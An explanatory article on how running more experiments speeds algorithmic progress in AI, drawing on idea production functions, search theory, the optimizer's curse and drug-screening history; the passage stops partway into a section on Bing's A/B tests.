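# Returns to experiment volume in producing algorithmic progress

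## What it means for experiments to have returns

Returns to experiment volume are the improvements in AI methods that developers gain by running more experiments. An experiment is a run, or a planned set of runs, that tests a change to how developers build, train or serve an AI model. Experiment volume is the number of experiments a developer completes in a given period. AI companies now report volumes well above those of a year ago. How much faster their methods improve as a result depends on whether each further experiment adds as much as the one before. Economists have studied the same question about research in general since the 1990s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

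### From an idea to a kept change

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of it. Before training starts, developers must choose the structure of the network, the procedure that adjusts it and the mix of text it learns from. Reasoning alone settles few of these choices. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, gives the example of arXiv, the online archive of scientific papers. In practice, training on these papers does not produce a stronger model, though a developer might expect such rich material to help. It can even make small models worse, because the papers are highly specialised and share one narrow academic style.

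Developers test an idea by changing a baseline, a design that already works, then training a model small enough to finish quickly and comparing it with the baseline. Practitioners call such a test an ablation. Hugging Face used ablations to design SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One idea it tested was grouped-query attention. Attention is the component that relates each word to the words before it, and in its standard version several parallel "heads" each keep their own set of stored results. Grouped-query attention has several heads share a set, which saves memory but could lower quality.

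The team ran its tests mainly on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the guide. The grouped version matched the standard one, so the team kept it. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so a test of that size uses about one seven-hundredth of the compute of the final run. Had quality dropped, the team would have gone back to the baseline and lost only the compute used for the test. A change that passes its test becomes part of a new baseline, which the next idea has to improve on.

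Hugging Face wants these tests to be fast, so that a team can try more ideas, and reliable enough to tell a better design from a worse one. These goals can conflict. A very short run counts as one experiment whether or not its result rises above the noise, and so does a flawless test of an irrelevant choice.

### Progress as a saving in computation

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the computation, A doubles. One simple measure in the paper is the training computation needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a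 language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

Older estimates are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a set level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

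These figures are more uncertain than they look. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10× a year when all kinds of training are counted, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Ho also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" a slight misnomer. He suspects too that some methods save far more computation in large models than in small ones, a difference that a single value of A doesn't capture.

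### Averages and margins, rates and levels

Fortune (2026) reported a case that shows why the word "returns" needs a careful definition. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI coding agent work for two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model sped up its training by 11%.

The hit rate, meaning the share of experiments that yield an improvement worth keeping, was about 3%. The average return was 11% divided by 700, or roughly 0.016 of a percentage point per experiment. Someone deciding whether to let the agent run for a third day needs to know the marginal return, which is what experiment 701 and those after it would add. It can't be calculated from the totals because it depends on when the improvements came. If they came evenly over the two days, the marginal return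 at the end was close to the average. If nearly all of them came on the first day, it was close to zero.

Economists usually express the relation between an input and an output as an elasticity, the percentage change in the output that follows a one per cent change in the input. It equals the marginal return divided by the average return, so with an elasticity of 0.5, the next unit of input adds half as much as the average unit so far.

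More experiments can also raise the rate of progress or the level reached. The rate rises if a laboratory that used to double its efficiency every eight months starts doubling it every six. If the laboratory instead gains one extra doubling and then returns to its old pace, its level is permanently higher but its rate has not lastingly changed. Much confusion about diminishing returns comes from mixing up the two, and an equation helps to separate them.

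### The idea production function

An idea production function relates research inputs, and the methods already found, to the rate at which methods improve. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data, including data on software. They write I for the research input; with E, for effort, the equation is:

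(dA/dt)/A = θ·E^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional rate of progress. dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency is rising, and dividing by A expresses that speed as a percentage of the current level. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale, and it is higher in fields where progress is easier. E is the current research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to that effort, so when λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. The exponent β (beta) governs how fast proportional improvements become harder to find as methods improve. The last factor shrinks as A grows if β is above zero. When β is zero, that factor equals 1, and a further 10% gain is as easy at a high level of efficiency as at a low one. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio λ/β, written r, the returns to research effort.

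Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β), and some authors write φ (phi) in place of 1 − β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this notation, so its condition for ideas becoming harder to find is φ < 1, which is equivalent to β > 0.

Suppose a laboratory triples its effort overnight. A has had no time to change, so only λ matters, and the rate of progress immediately rises by a factor of 3^λ, which is 3 when λ is 1, 1.73 when λ is 0.5, and 1.32 when λ is 0.25. Compounding widens these differences. If the laboratory's efficiency had been tripling each year, and we assume β is zero so that the new rate lasts, its yearly gain becomes 27-fold when λ is 1, about 6.7-fold when λ is 0.5, and about 4.2-fold when λ is 0.25.

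### When parallel efforts overlap

A λ below 1 means that efforts made at the same time partly duplicate one another, which economists call "stepping on toes". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm.

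Besides the problem of duplication, experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a good follow-up experiment often has to wait for the result of the first. Extra computers let a laboratory run more lines of work in parallel, but they don't shorten any of them. The researchers, whether human or AI, must also divide the work sensibly and learn from each other's results.

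Trammell also criticises the equation itself, because with any fixed λ above zero, enough effort can produce any rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort would speed progress up tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase would speed it up a hundredfold. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers arriving today could double productivity within ten minutes, because someone still has to identify, install and test each improvement in turn. On this view, the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how much effort a field can absorb at once, and the limit rises only as those tools improve. A constant λ may therefore be accurate for a moderate increase in experiments but misleading for a thousandfold one.

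### When improvements become harder to find

Overlap acts at once. Increasing difficulty builds up over time, and its effect appears when one solves the equation. Suppose effort stays constant and β is above zero. Multiplying both sides by A^β leaves a constant, θ·E^λ, on the right, while the left side becomes the rate of change of A^β divided by β. So A^β rises in a straight line. With A₀ for the starting level and t for the time elapsed:

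A^β = A₀^β + β·θ·E^λ·t

This is the constant-effort case of the general solution in *Estimating Idea Production*. After a long time the starting term hardly matters, and A is approximately (β·θ·t)^(1/β) multiplied by E^(λ/β). Effort affects only the last factor, so a laboratory that permanently doubles its effort eventually reaches about 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached. That is 1.41 times if r is 0.5, twice if r is 1, and four times if r is 2.

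For illustration only, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1, and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year.

| Years after effort doubles | A with unchanged effort | A with doubled effort | Ratio of levels | Ratio of rates of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 20.6 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 121 | 229 | 1.89 | 1.03 |

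The laboratory with doubled effort starts out improving 41% faster. Because it reaches the harder improvements sooner, its speed advantage shrinks to 9% within five years, but its lead in level of efficiency keeps growing towards a factor of two. Someone who measured only the speed-up in year five would conclude that doubling the effort had achieved little, although by then the laboratory would need 40% less computation for the same result than it would have needed without the doubling.

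When β is zero, efficiency grows exponentially with constant effort. Doubling effort permanently multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so the gap in levels keeps widening. When β is above zero, progress slows at constant effort, and only growing effort can hold its rate steady. A then grows r times as fast as E. Smooth progress over many years is therefore compatible with sharply diminishing returns, provided the field kept adding people and machines. Researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

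The solution also gives a way to distinguish overlap from increasing difficulty. Suppose effort is proportional to the number of experiments, and a laboratory can run 1,000 in total. If λ is 1, it reaches the same final efficiency whether it runs them over one month or ten. If λ is 0.5, the slower schedule raises A^β by about 3.2 times as much, because each experiment can build on more of the earlier ones. Spreading experiments out therefore reduces the loss from overlap, but it doesn't make ideas easier to find. Trammell proposes measuring overlap directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, and seeing at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

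### When another input runs short

The equation treats research effort, E, as a single quantity, but a laboratory produces it from several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues model research effort as a combination of human researchers, the computation that experiments use, and the computation that runs AI systems doing research. Laboratories increasingly use these systems to write code and plan tests.

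How these inputs combine depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu give the argument for this case in AI research, which is that more thinking can save computation because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. The opposing argument is that every idea eventually needs a test that takes a lot of computation. If that is right, σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. Adding labour to a fixed stock of computers then raises total effort only up to a ceiling. Similarly, a team that can interpret 100 results a week gains little when its agents start delivering 300, even if no two experiments overlap and good ideas remain plentiful. More judgement would restore the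 returns.

For the same reason, experiment volume is only part of E. Each experiment takes compute, code and someone's time, and a count of experiments measures none of these. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. A lab with a fixed compute budget can triple its experiment count by making each run a third as large, but the effect on E depends on how much researchers can still learn from a smaller run.

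As models grow, a laboratory can run fewer full-scale experiments with the same amount of computation. Whitfill and Wu measure how many experiments close in size to the largest current models a laboratory can run by dividing its research computation by the computation one such model needs. If both triple, the number of experiments stays the same. The laboratory can get around this limit only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones. If experiments that use a thousandth of the computation predict full-scale results reliably, the laboratory can run a thousand of them in place of one full-scale test.

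## What the theory of search predicts when more ideas are tried

Search theory tries to explain the values of λ and β, which the idea production function takes as given. Without that explanation, a laboratory that replaces one full-scale test with a thousand small ones can't use the function to predict what it is likely to find. Search theory treats research as drawing ideas from a pool, where each idea's value is unknown until someone tests it. The value of N draws then depends on how widely the ideas vary in value and on whether the laboratory can use every good idea it finds or only the best one.

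### The best of N draws

For some choices, a team can use only one of the options it tries. A training run normally uses one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly the model adjusts itself at each stage), so a team that tests a hundred schedules benefits only from the best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives a general result for such cases. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a single draw is worth more than x, and let Z be the best of N independent draws. Z is below x only if all N draws are, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^N. It follows that as N grows, N·F̄(Z) converges to a random variable with an average of 1, whatever distribution the draws come from. The chance that the next draw beats the best so far is therefore about 1/N.

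Setting F̄(Z) equal to 1/N and solving for Z gives the growth of the best draw:

- For an exponential distribution, F̄(x) = e^(−x), so Z is about ln N.
- For a Pareto distribution, F̄(x) = x^(−α), so Z is about N^(1/α). A smaller α means a thicker tail, with more ideas of exceptional value.
- For a normal distribution, the tail falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so Z is about √(2 ln N).

The table shows the average value of the best draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 3.

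| Number of draws, N | Normal | Exponential | Pareto (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 29.2 |

The square-root formula alone isn't accurate enough for the normal column. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to computing these values, calls it hopelessly inaccurate in small samples. At N = 10, the formula gives 2.1, while the exact value is 1.5. For the larger values, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a closer approximation, (0.2069·ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

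Doubling the number of draws from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the expected best by about 6% in the normal case, 9% in the exponential case and 26% in the Pareto case. The Pareto figure stays at 26% for every later doubling, while the other two keep falling. At ten draws, the exponential and Pareto columns have the same value. A laboratory can't tell from a handful of results which tail it is drawing from, although the return on its next thousand experiments depends on which one it is. Drug screens and online product tests have much longer records, which give some evidence on the tails that occur in practice.

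The shape of the returns also depends on the scale used to measure them. Jones points out that the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution. If researchers measure savings in doublings of efficiency and find an exponential distribution, then efficiency itself has a Pareto tail. The same experiments would show logarithmic returns when measured in doublings and a constant elasticity when measured in efficiency itself.

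### When gains add up

The 1/N rule also predicts how many improvements a search should find. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, adds up the probabilities that each idea sets a record, which are 1 for the first idea, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The expected total is about ln N + 0.577, or 7.5 records in the first 1,000 draws and only 2.3 more in the next 9,000. For 700 draws it is about 7, but Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. That is hard to reconcile with a search in which each improvement replaces the last. All 20 could also be used together in the same model, so they behaved more like cumulative additions.

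Suppose 2% of ideas work, and each one that works makes training 1% more efficient regardless of what else the laboratory has adopted. If the pool of ideas never runs down, the expected number of improvements from trying N ideas is 0.02·N. This is the case of λ = 1 and β = 0, where experiment 10,000 has the same expected percentage gain as experiment 10.

Suppose the pool holds only 2,000 ideas, 40 of which work. A laboratory that keeps perfect records tests each idea once and finds nothing more after the 2,000th. A laboratory without such records draws ideas at random and sometimes repeats them, so after N tests it has found about 40·(1 − e^(−N/2,000)) improvements.

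| Experiments | Improvements, unlimited pool | Improvements, 2,000 ideas, no repeats | Improvements, 2,000 ideas, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 15.7 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 39.7 |

Efficiency rises about 7.3-fold with 200 improvements of 1% each, but only by about half with 40. The two cases look alike for the first hundred experiments, and a laboratory with good records would see no slowdown until it ran out of ideas. Steady returns so far are therefore weak evidence about how much improvement remains. In practice the decline probably starts earlier than the table suggests, because improvements differ in size and researchers tend to pursue the easiest ones first.

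### Kortum's model of innovation

The same search problem can describe a whole economy. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why research employment in the United States had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, which the earlier working paper describes in full, researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and each idea is a way of making some product at a quality drawn from a fixed distribution. A researcher gets a patent only if the new quality beats the best one so far for that product. The rate of patenting therefore equals current research divided by the stock of all past research. Patenting holds steady if research grows by a constant percentage, because the stock grows at the same rate, but it declines if research stays flat.

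A laboratory that has tried 1,000 ideas for one component and tries 100 more a month can expect about 0.1 improvements a month. If it triples its pace to 300 ideas a month, the rate rises to about 0.3 at first. Ten months later it has tried 4,000 ideas, and the rate has fallen to 300/4,000, or 0.075 a month. At its old pace it would have tried 2,000 ideas, and the rate would be 100/2,000, or 0.05. By then the tripled pace yields only 50% more improvements per month, and both rates are still falling.

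Growth also depends on the size of each improvement. To get steady percentage growth from a steady flow of patents, Kortum needs patents to improve on the existing technique by the same average percentage, however good that technique is. Only the Pareto distribution has this property. With α = 3, each new record beats the old one by 50% on average, and the best technique improves a third as fast, in percentage terms, as the stock of past research grows.

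In the notation of the idea production function, this means β = α, and λ = 1 because independent draws do not interfere with each other. So r is 1/α, and a permanent doubling of research eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^(1/α). Kortum noted that econometric estimates of the corresponding elasticity for industrial research were generally below 0.1. At 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only 7%. Those estimates concern ordinary industries in the late twentieth century, and the model does not require AI research to have the same tail parameter α.

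Kortum's model assumes that the pool of undiscovered techniques never changes, so a breakthrough can't make later ideas better. This assumption makes the model's predictions much more pessimistic. Kortum left out such spillovers to keep the model simple and suggested that later work could allow successful research to shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques.

### Weitzman's model of recombined ideas

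Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, starts from the opposite assumption, that each discovery adds to the supply of possible ideas. He compares producing ideas to the work of an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by crossing existing ones. A set of A useful ideas gives A(A − 1)/2 pairs to try, or 4,950 for 100 ideas and 19,900 for 200. If growth depended only on the supply of pairs, it would accelerate without limit.

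Testing takes resources, however. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) restates the model with the number of new useful ideas equal to H·π(J/H), where H is the number of untested combinations, J is the resources for testing them, and π is the probability that a combination succeeds. That probability rises with the resources spent per combination, but at a diminishing rate. The number of useful ideas therefore doubles if H and J both double, but rises by less if only J does.

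How far the yield falls short of proportional growth depends on how many combinations are available. Take π(x) = x/(1 + x), chosen here for easy arithmetic. With 100 combinations, raising J from 100 to 200 lifts the yield from 50 new ideas to 67, a gain of one third. With 10,000 combinations, the same increase nearly doubles the yield, from 99 to 196. As the number of combinations grows, spending per combination approaches zero, and the yield becomes nearly proportional to J. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends the model and describes long-run growth as limited by the resources for turning ideas into useful knowledge.

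Weitzman's result is the most favorable to experiment volume in the economic literature on search. In his model, when good combinations are abundant, doubling the number of tests doubles the number of discoveries. But a fixed number of discoveries added each year is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. In the idea production function, the result corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1 if A counts useful ideas. The economy in his model grows at a steady percentage rate only because it spends a constant share of its growing output on research.

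Jones combines the two models by treating ideas as recipes made from a list of ingredients. Each recipe's value is a random draw, and researchers use the best recipe. The maximum of draws from an exponential distribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, but M ingredients make 2^M recipes, so the best recipe's value grows in proportion to M. Steady economic growth then doesn't require a Pareto tail. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected in a seminar that most combinations are bad ones, like chicken ice cream. The result holds even so, provided researchers learn the value of every recipe each time they add an ingredient.

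An AI laboratory that must run each recipe as a separate experiment can't do this. Ten optional changes to a training procedure give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Testing every combination with an eleventh change would take another 1,024 runs, and each further change would double the total again. Such a laboratory can test only as many recipes as it runs experiments, so its gains again grow only logarithmically with the number of experiments. It can avoid this limit only to the extent that its researchers can predict how changes interact, or can reasonably assume that they don't.

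The models also predict different flows of discoveries. With a Pareto tail, a constant flow of large improvements is enough for steady growth, whereas with thin tails improvements are small in percentage terms and their number has to keep rising. Jones finds that patents and academic publications have risen substantially over time and counts this in favour of the combinatorial model. Kortum had found no trend in patents, but he counted only inventions first patented at home and acknowledged that counting all patents granted in the United States would show a rise. A laboratory can check this more directly in its own log of kept changes. If successive records for one component arrive less often but remain as large in percentage terms, the tail for that component is probably thick.

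### How noise produces false winners

Real experiments only estimate an idea's value, with some random error that the discussion so far has ignored. Two training runs of the same design can finish with slightly different scores because the starting values and the order of the data vary at random. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because a lucky error makes an option more likely to be chosen.

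In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 ideas make training 1% more efficient and 980 do nothing. If each idea is tested once and the error in a test has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest-scoring useless idea will appear to improve efficiency by about 3.2% and the highest-scoring useful one by about 2.9%. The top-ranked idea is useful only about 27% of the time.

The exaggeration grows with the number of trials. The best of 10 useless ideas appears to gain 1.5% and the best of 10,000 appears to gain 3.9%, by the same arithmetic as in the normal column above. If good ideas are depleted, so that the laboratory tests 9,000 more and none of them works, the chance that the top-ranked idea is genuine drops to about 6%. The problem eases when true effects are large relative to the noise. Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their paper that the expected disappointment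 shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

If the laboratory adopts every idea that appears to gain at least 2% in its single test, it adopts about 22 useless ideas and 3 useful ones. The 25 apparent gains add up to 61 percentage points, but the true gain is about 3 points.

Re-validation, which means rerunning an apparent improvement many times to see whether it was real, deals with most of this. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so 16 fresh runs reduce it from 1 percentage point to 0.25. The table assumes that when an idea passes the first test, the laboratory reruns it 16 times and keeps it if the new average is at least 0.5%.

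| Which ideas get 16 fresh runs | Total runs, including first tests | Useful ideas kept | Useless ideas kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an apparent gain of at least 2% | about 1,400 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Those with an apparent gain of at least 1% | about 3,600 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| All 1,000, with no first test | 16,000 | 19.5 | 22 |

A strict first test uses few runs but rejects 17 of the 20 useful ideas. The looser one takes about 370 runs for each useful idea it keeps, compared with about 450 for the strict one and 820 for testing every idea thoroughly. Even the best of these policies spends most of its runs on re-validation. An effect half as large needs four times as many runs for the same certainty, so as the remaining improvements get smaller, a laboratory can run far more experiments and confirm no more ideas than before.

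Statistical adjustment can partly replace reruns. If a laboratory knows that 2% of ideas work and how large the effects usually are, it should treat an apparent gain of 3% as a one-in-five chance of a real 1% gain, or 0.2% on average. Smith and Winkler use a version of this method, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, identifies as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method corrects the estimated gain, but the laboratory still needs more runs to find out which ideas work.

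### Experiments in sequence

Parallel experiments finish sooner, but the team can't use the results of one to design another. Suppose training is stable below some learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and fails above it, and a team wants to find the boundary. Ten tests spread evenly over the range and run at once narrow it to one eleventh of the range. Ten tests in sequence, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to 1/1,024. Matching that in a single round would take 1,023 tests. Even one pause to look at the results helps a good deal, since two rounds of five tests narrow the boundary to 1/36 of the range.

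A similar advantage appears when experiments build on the current best design. Suppose each variation changes its parent's score by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ignore measurement noise. If a team tests 1,000 variations of the original design at once, it can expect the best one to gain 3.2. If it instead runs ten rounds of 100, starting each from the best design of the previous round, it can expect a total gain of 10 × 2.5, or 25. This calculation assumes that every new design is as easy to improve as the last. If improvements became harder to find, the advantage would be smaller, though later rounds would still start from a better design.

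This is one possible reason for λ to be below 1. If the time per round stays fixed and the batch doubles from 100 variations to 200, the expected gain per round rises from 2.51 to 2.75, or 9%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.13. Tripling the batch to 300 raises the gain by about 15%. Returns diminish like this even if no two experiments are duplicates, because only the best variation goes into the next design. If the team could adopt all the successful variations, as in the stacking case, doubling the batch would double the gain and λ would be close to 1.

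The gain from running more experiments therefore depends on how a laboratory adds them. A laboratory that halves the time each experiment takes can run twice as many rounds, and each round can use what the last one found. A laboratory that buys twice as many machines can run twice as many experiments in each round. Both double their experiments, but in the ten-round example the first would make about twice as much progress as before, and the second would make 9% more.

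### Draws that are neither independent nor equally good

The formulas for the best draw assume that ideas are independent and equally promising. Laboratories constantly violate both assumptions, which can raise or lower the returns to trying more ideas.

Many experiments are close variants of one another. If 1,000 experiments consist of 20 nearly identical versions of each of 50 ideas, the expected best result under a normal distribution is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for 50 draws. A system that generates variants automatically could therefore run many more experiments while adding little to the search. The repeated tests would still help separate real effects from noise.

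Researchers also usually test the ideas they believe in first. If their judgement is any good, later draws come from a worse part of the pool, and improvements become rare faster than the 1/N rule predicts. But a success can open up ideas that made no sense before. Jones observes that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. In Jones's model, the underlying distribution stays fixed, but new ideas become ingredients for later ones, so the order of discovery matters.

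*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) builds some of these departures into a growth model. In the model, most combinations of existing knowledge are worthless, many of the useful ones are already in use, and researchers partly duplicate each other's discoveries. Better prediction of which combinations will work could offset this by directing researchers to more promising ones. For example, if idea quality is normally distributed, going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 raises the expected best by 0.2 standard deviations. Choosing ideas that are 0.2 standard deviations better on average, with the same spread, achieves the same gain without extra experiments. Going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 raises the expected best by only as much as a 0.6 standard deviation improvement in the average idea.

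When gains stack, however, doubling the hit rate from 2% to 4% doubles the number of improvements, and so does doubling the number of experiments, as long as the pool of ideas lasts. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search in four stages: choosing a question, coming up with an idea, designing a test and running it. They measure scientific productivity by multiplying the productivities of the four stages, so a team that doubles its productivity in testing while its productivity in choosing questions falls by half is no more productive overall.

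## Drug screening and online product tests, where experiment counts rose many times over

Drug developers and internet companies multiplied their experiments long before AI laboratories did. New drugs per dollar of research spending fell for sixty years, even as screening became far cheaper. By contrast, economists estimate that running 20% more product tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing would bring nearly 20% more improvement. How well a cheap test predicts the result that matters explains much of this difference.

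### Eroom's law

Drug discovery usually starts with a large collection of molecules. Chemists screen them with quick laboratory tests, try the promising ones in cells and animals, and take a few into trials with patients. Each stage costs more per molecule than the one before.

The early stages of drug discovery became far more productive, according to a 2012 review quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016). During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Automated screening cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to act on, became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

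In that review, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) also found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after inflation. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. At that rate, new drugs per dollar fell by nearly four fifths during the two decades of the 800-fold gain in chemistry. By 2010 each new drug took an average of $2.17 billion in research spending, including spending on failures, according to the blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

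*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a reader's summary of the review, lists three of the main causes the review proposed. New drugs have to improve on existing ones, regulators have become stricter, and companies have moved towards screening molecules against a single biological target while their understanding of disease remains incomplete. Scannell and colleagues called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A successful old drug stays on the market, so it lowers the value of undiscovered drugs without making them harder to find.

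Tougher competition and regulation would have reduced approvals per dollar even if screening had worked perfectly, so the 80-fold fall is a poor measure of the returns to screening. The failure rate in clinical trials is a better measure, and drug candidates were more likely to fail in the 2010s than in the 1970s. If companies had used their extra screening to pick better candidates, fewer should have failed, unless something else had made success harder. Failures also account for most of the cost of a new drug, so cheaper screening saves little money unless it helps companies choose better candidates for trials.

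### Why a more accurate test can outweigh a larger search

Scannell and Bosley built a model to explain how so much extra screening could achieve so little. In the model, each candidate drug has a score on a screening test and a true quality, which developers learn only from patients and regulators. The correlation between the two, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. It is 1 if the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if the scores carry no information about quality. In the main version, score and quality both follow a normal distribution.

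In the model, a developer accepts a candidate if its score passes a threshold. A higher threshold requires more screening, because a developer who accepts only the top thousandth of candidates must test about 1,000 for each one accepted. The threshold therefore also measures experiment volume. A candidate would succeed if its true quality passes a second threshold. The model calculates the probability that an accepted candidate would succeed.

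The table applies the model to a search in which 1% of all candidates are good enough to succeed. It gives the share of accepted candidates that are good.

| Correlation between test and outcome | 100 screened per candidate accepted | 1,000 screened | 10,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 72% | 91% |

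With a correlation of 0.5, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the success rate from 23% to 34%. Improving the correlation to 0.6 achieves about the same with no extra screening. More screening helps little when the test is very poor. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundredfold increase in screening raises the success rate only from 1.9% to 2.6%, while a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 3.4%. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation had a larger effect than a tenfold change in throughput, and could offset even a hundredfold change. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to measure.

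The table also shows that a drop in correlation could cancel the gain from screening more candidates. If a company used automation to go from 1,000 candidates to 10,000, but the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.5, its success rate would slip from 35% to 34%.

Several poor tests in a row don't easily replace a good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a search in which a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that correlates at 0.9 with the outcome requires 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three successive tests that correlate at only 0.6 with the outcome and with each other require 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad. Adding a test can even make the selection worse if the new test correlates closely with an earlier one but only weakly with results in patients.

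Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that predictive validity declined because good laboratory models fall out of use. A model that predicts a disease well leads to effective treatments, and research then moves to diseases without good models. Those diseases remain uncured, so researchers keep using the bad models. Managers may add to the problem, since they can easily count molecules screened but can only guess at predictive validity. Earlier drug discovery had very low throughput, but doctors often observed the effects of new compounds directly in patients, which was a highly relevant test.

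The hypothesis is plausible but hard to check. Nobody can put a large number of molecules through many laboratory models and then through human trials, so the correlations between laboratory and human results are mostly unknown. Scannell and Bosley showed that modest declines in these correlations would be enough to explain the industry's record, but not that the declines happened. Their calculations also depend on the assumed distributions, although they report that other distributions often gave similar results.

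Drug approvals picked up from about 2012. Scannell and Bosley credit more predictive models for certain cancers and for rare diseases with strong, simple genetic causes, where molecular diagnosis helps match the laboratory model to the patient's illness. If they are right, better models helped raise approvals after larger searches had failed to. However, their figures for approvals per dollar stop in 2010, so the rise could also come from higher spending.

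### Many small tests at Bing

Internet companies run A/B tests, in which some users see a changed version of a product and others see the existing one. These tests measure changes on real users, so they avoid much of the gap between laboratory and patient in drug screening. Bing reported in 2013 that it had more than 250 tests running on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 at once.

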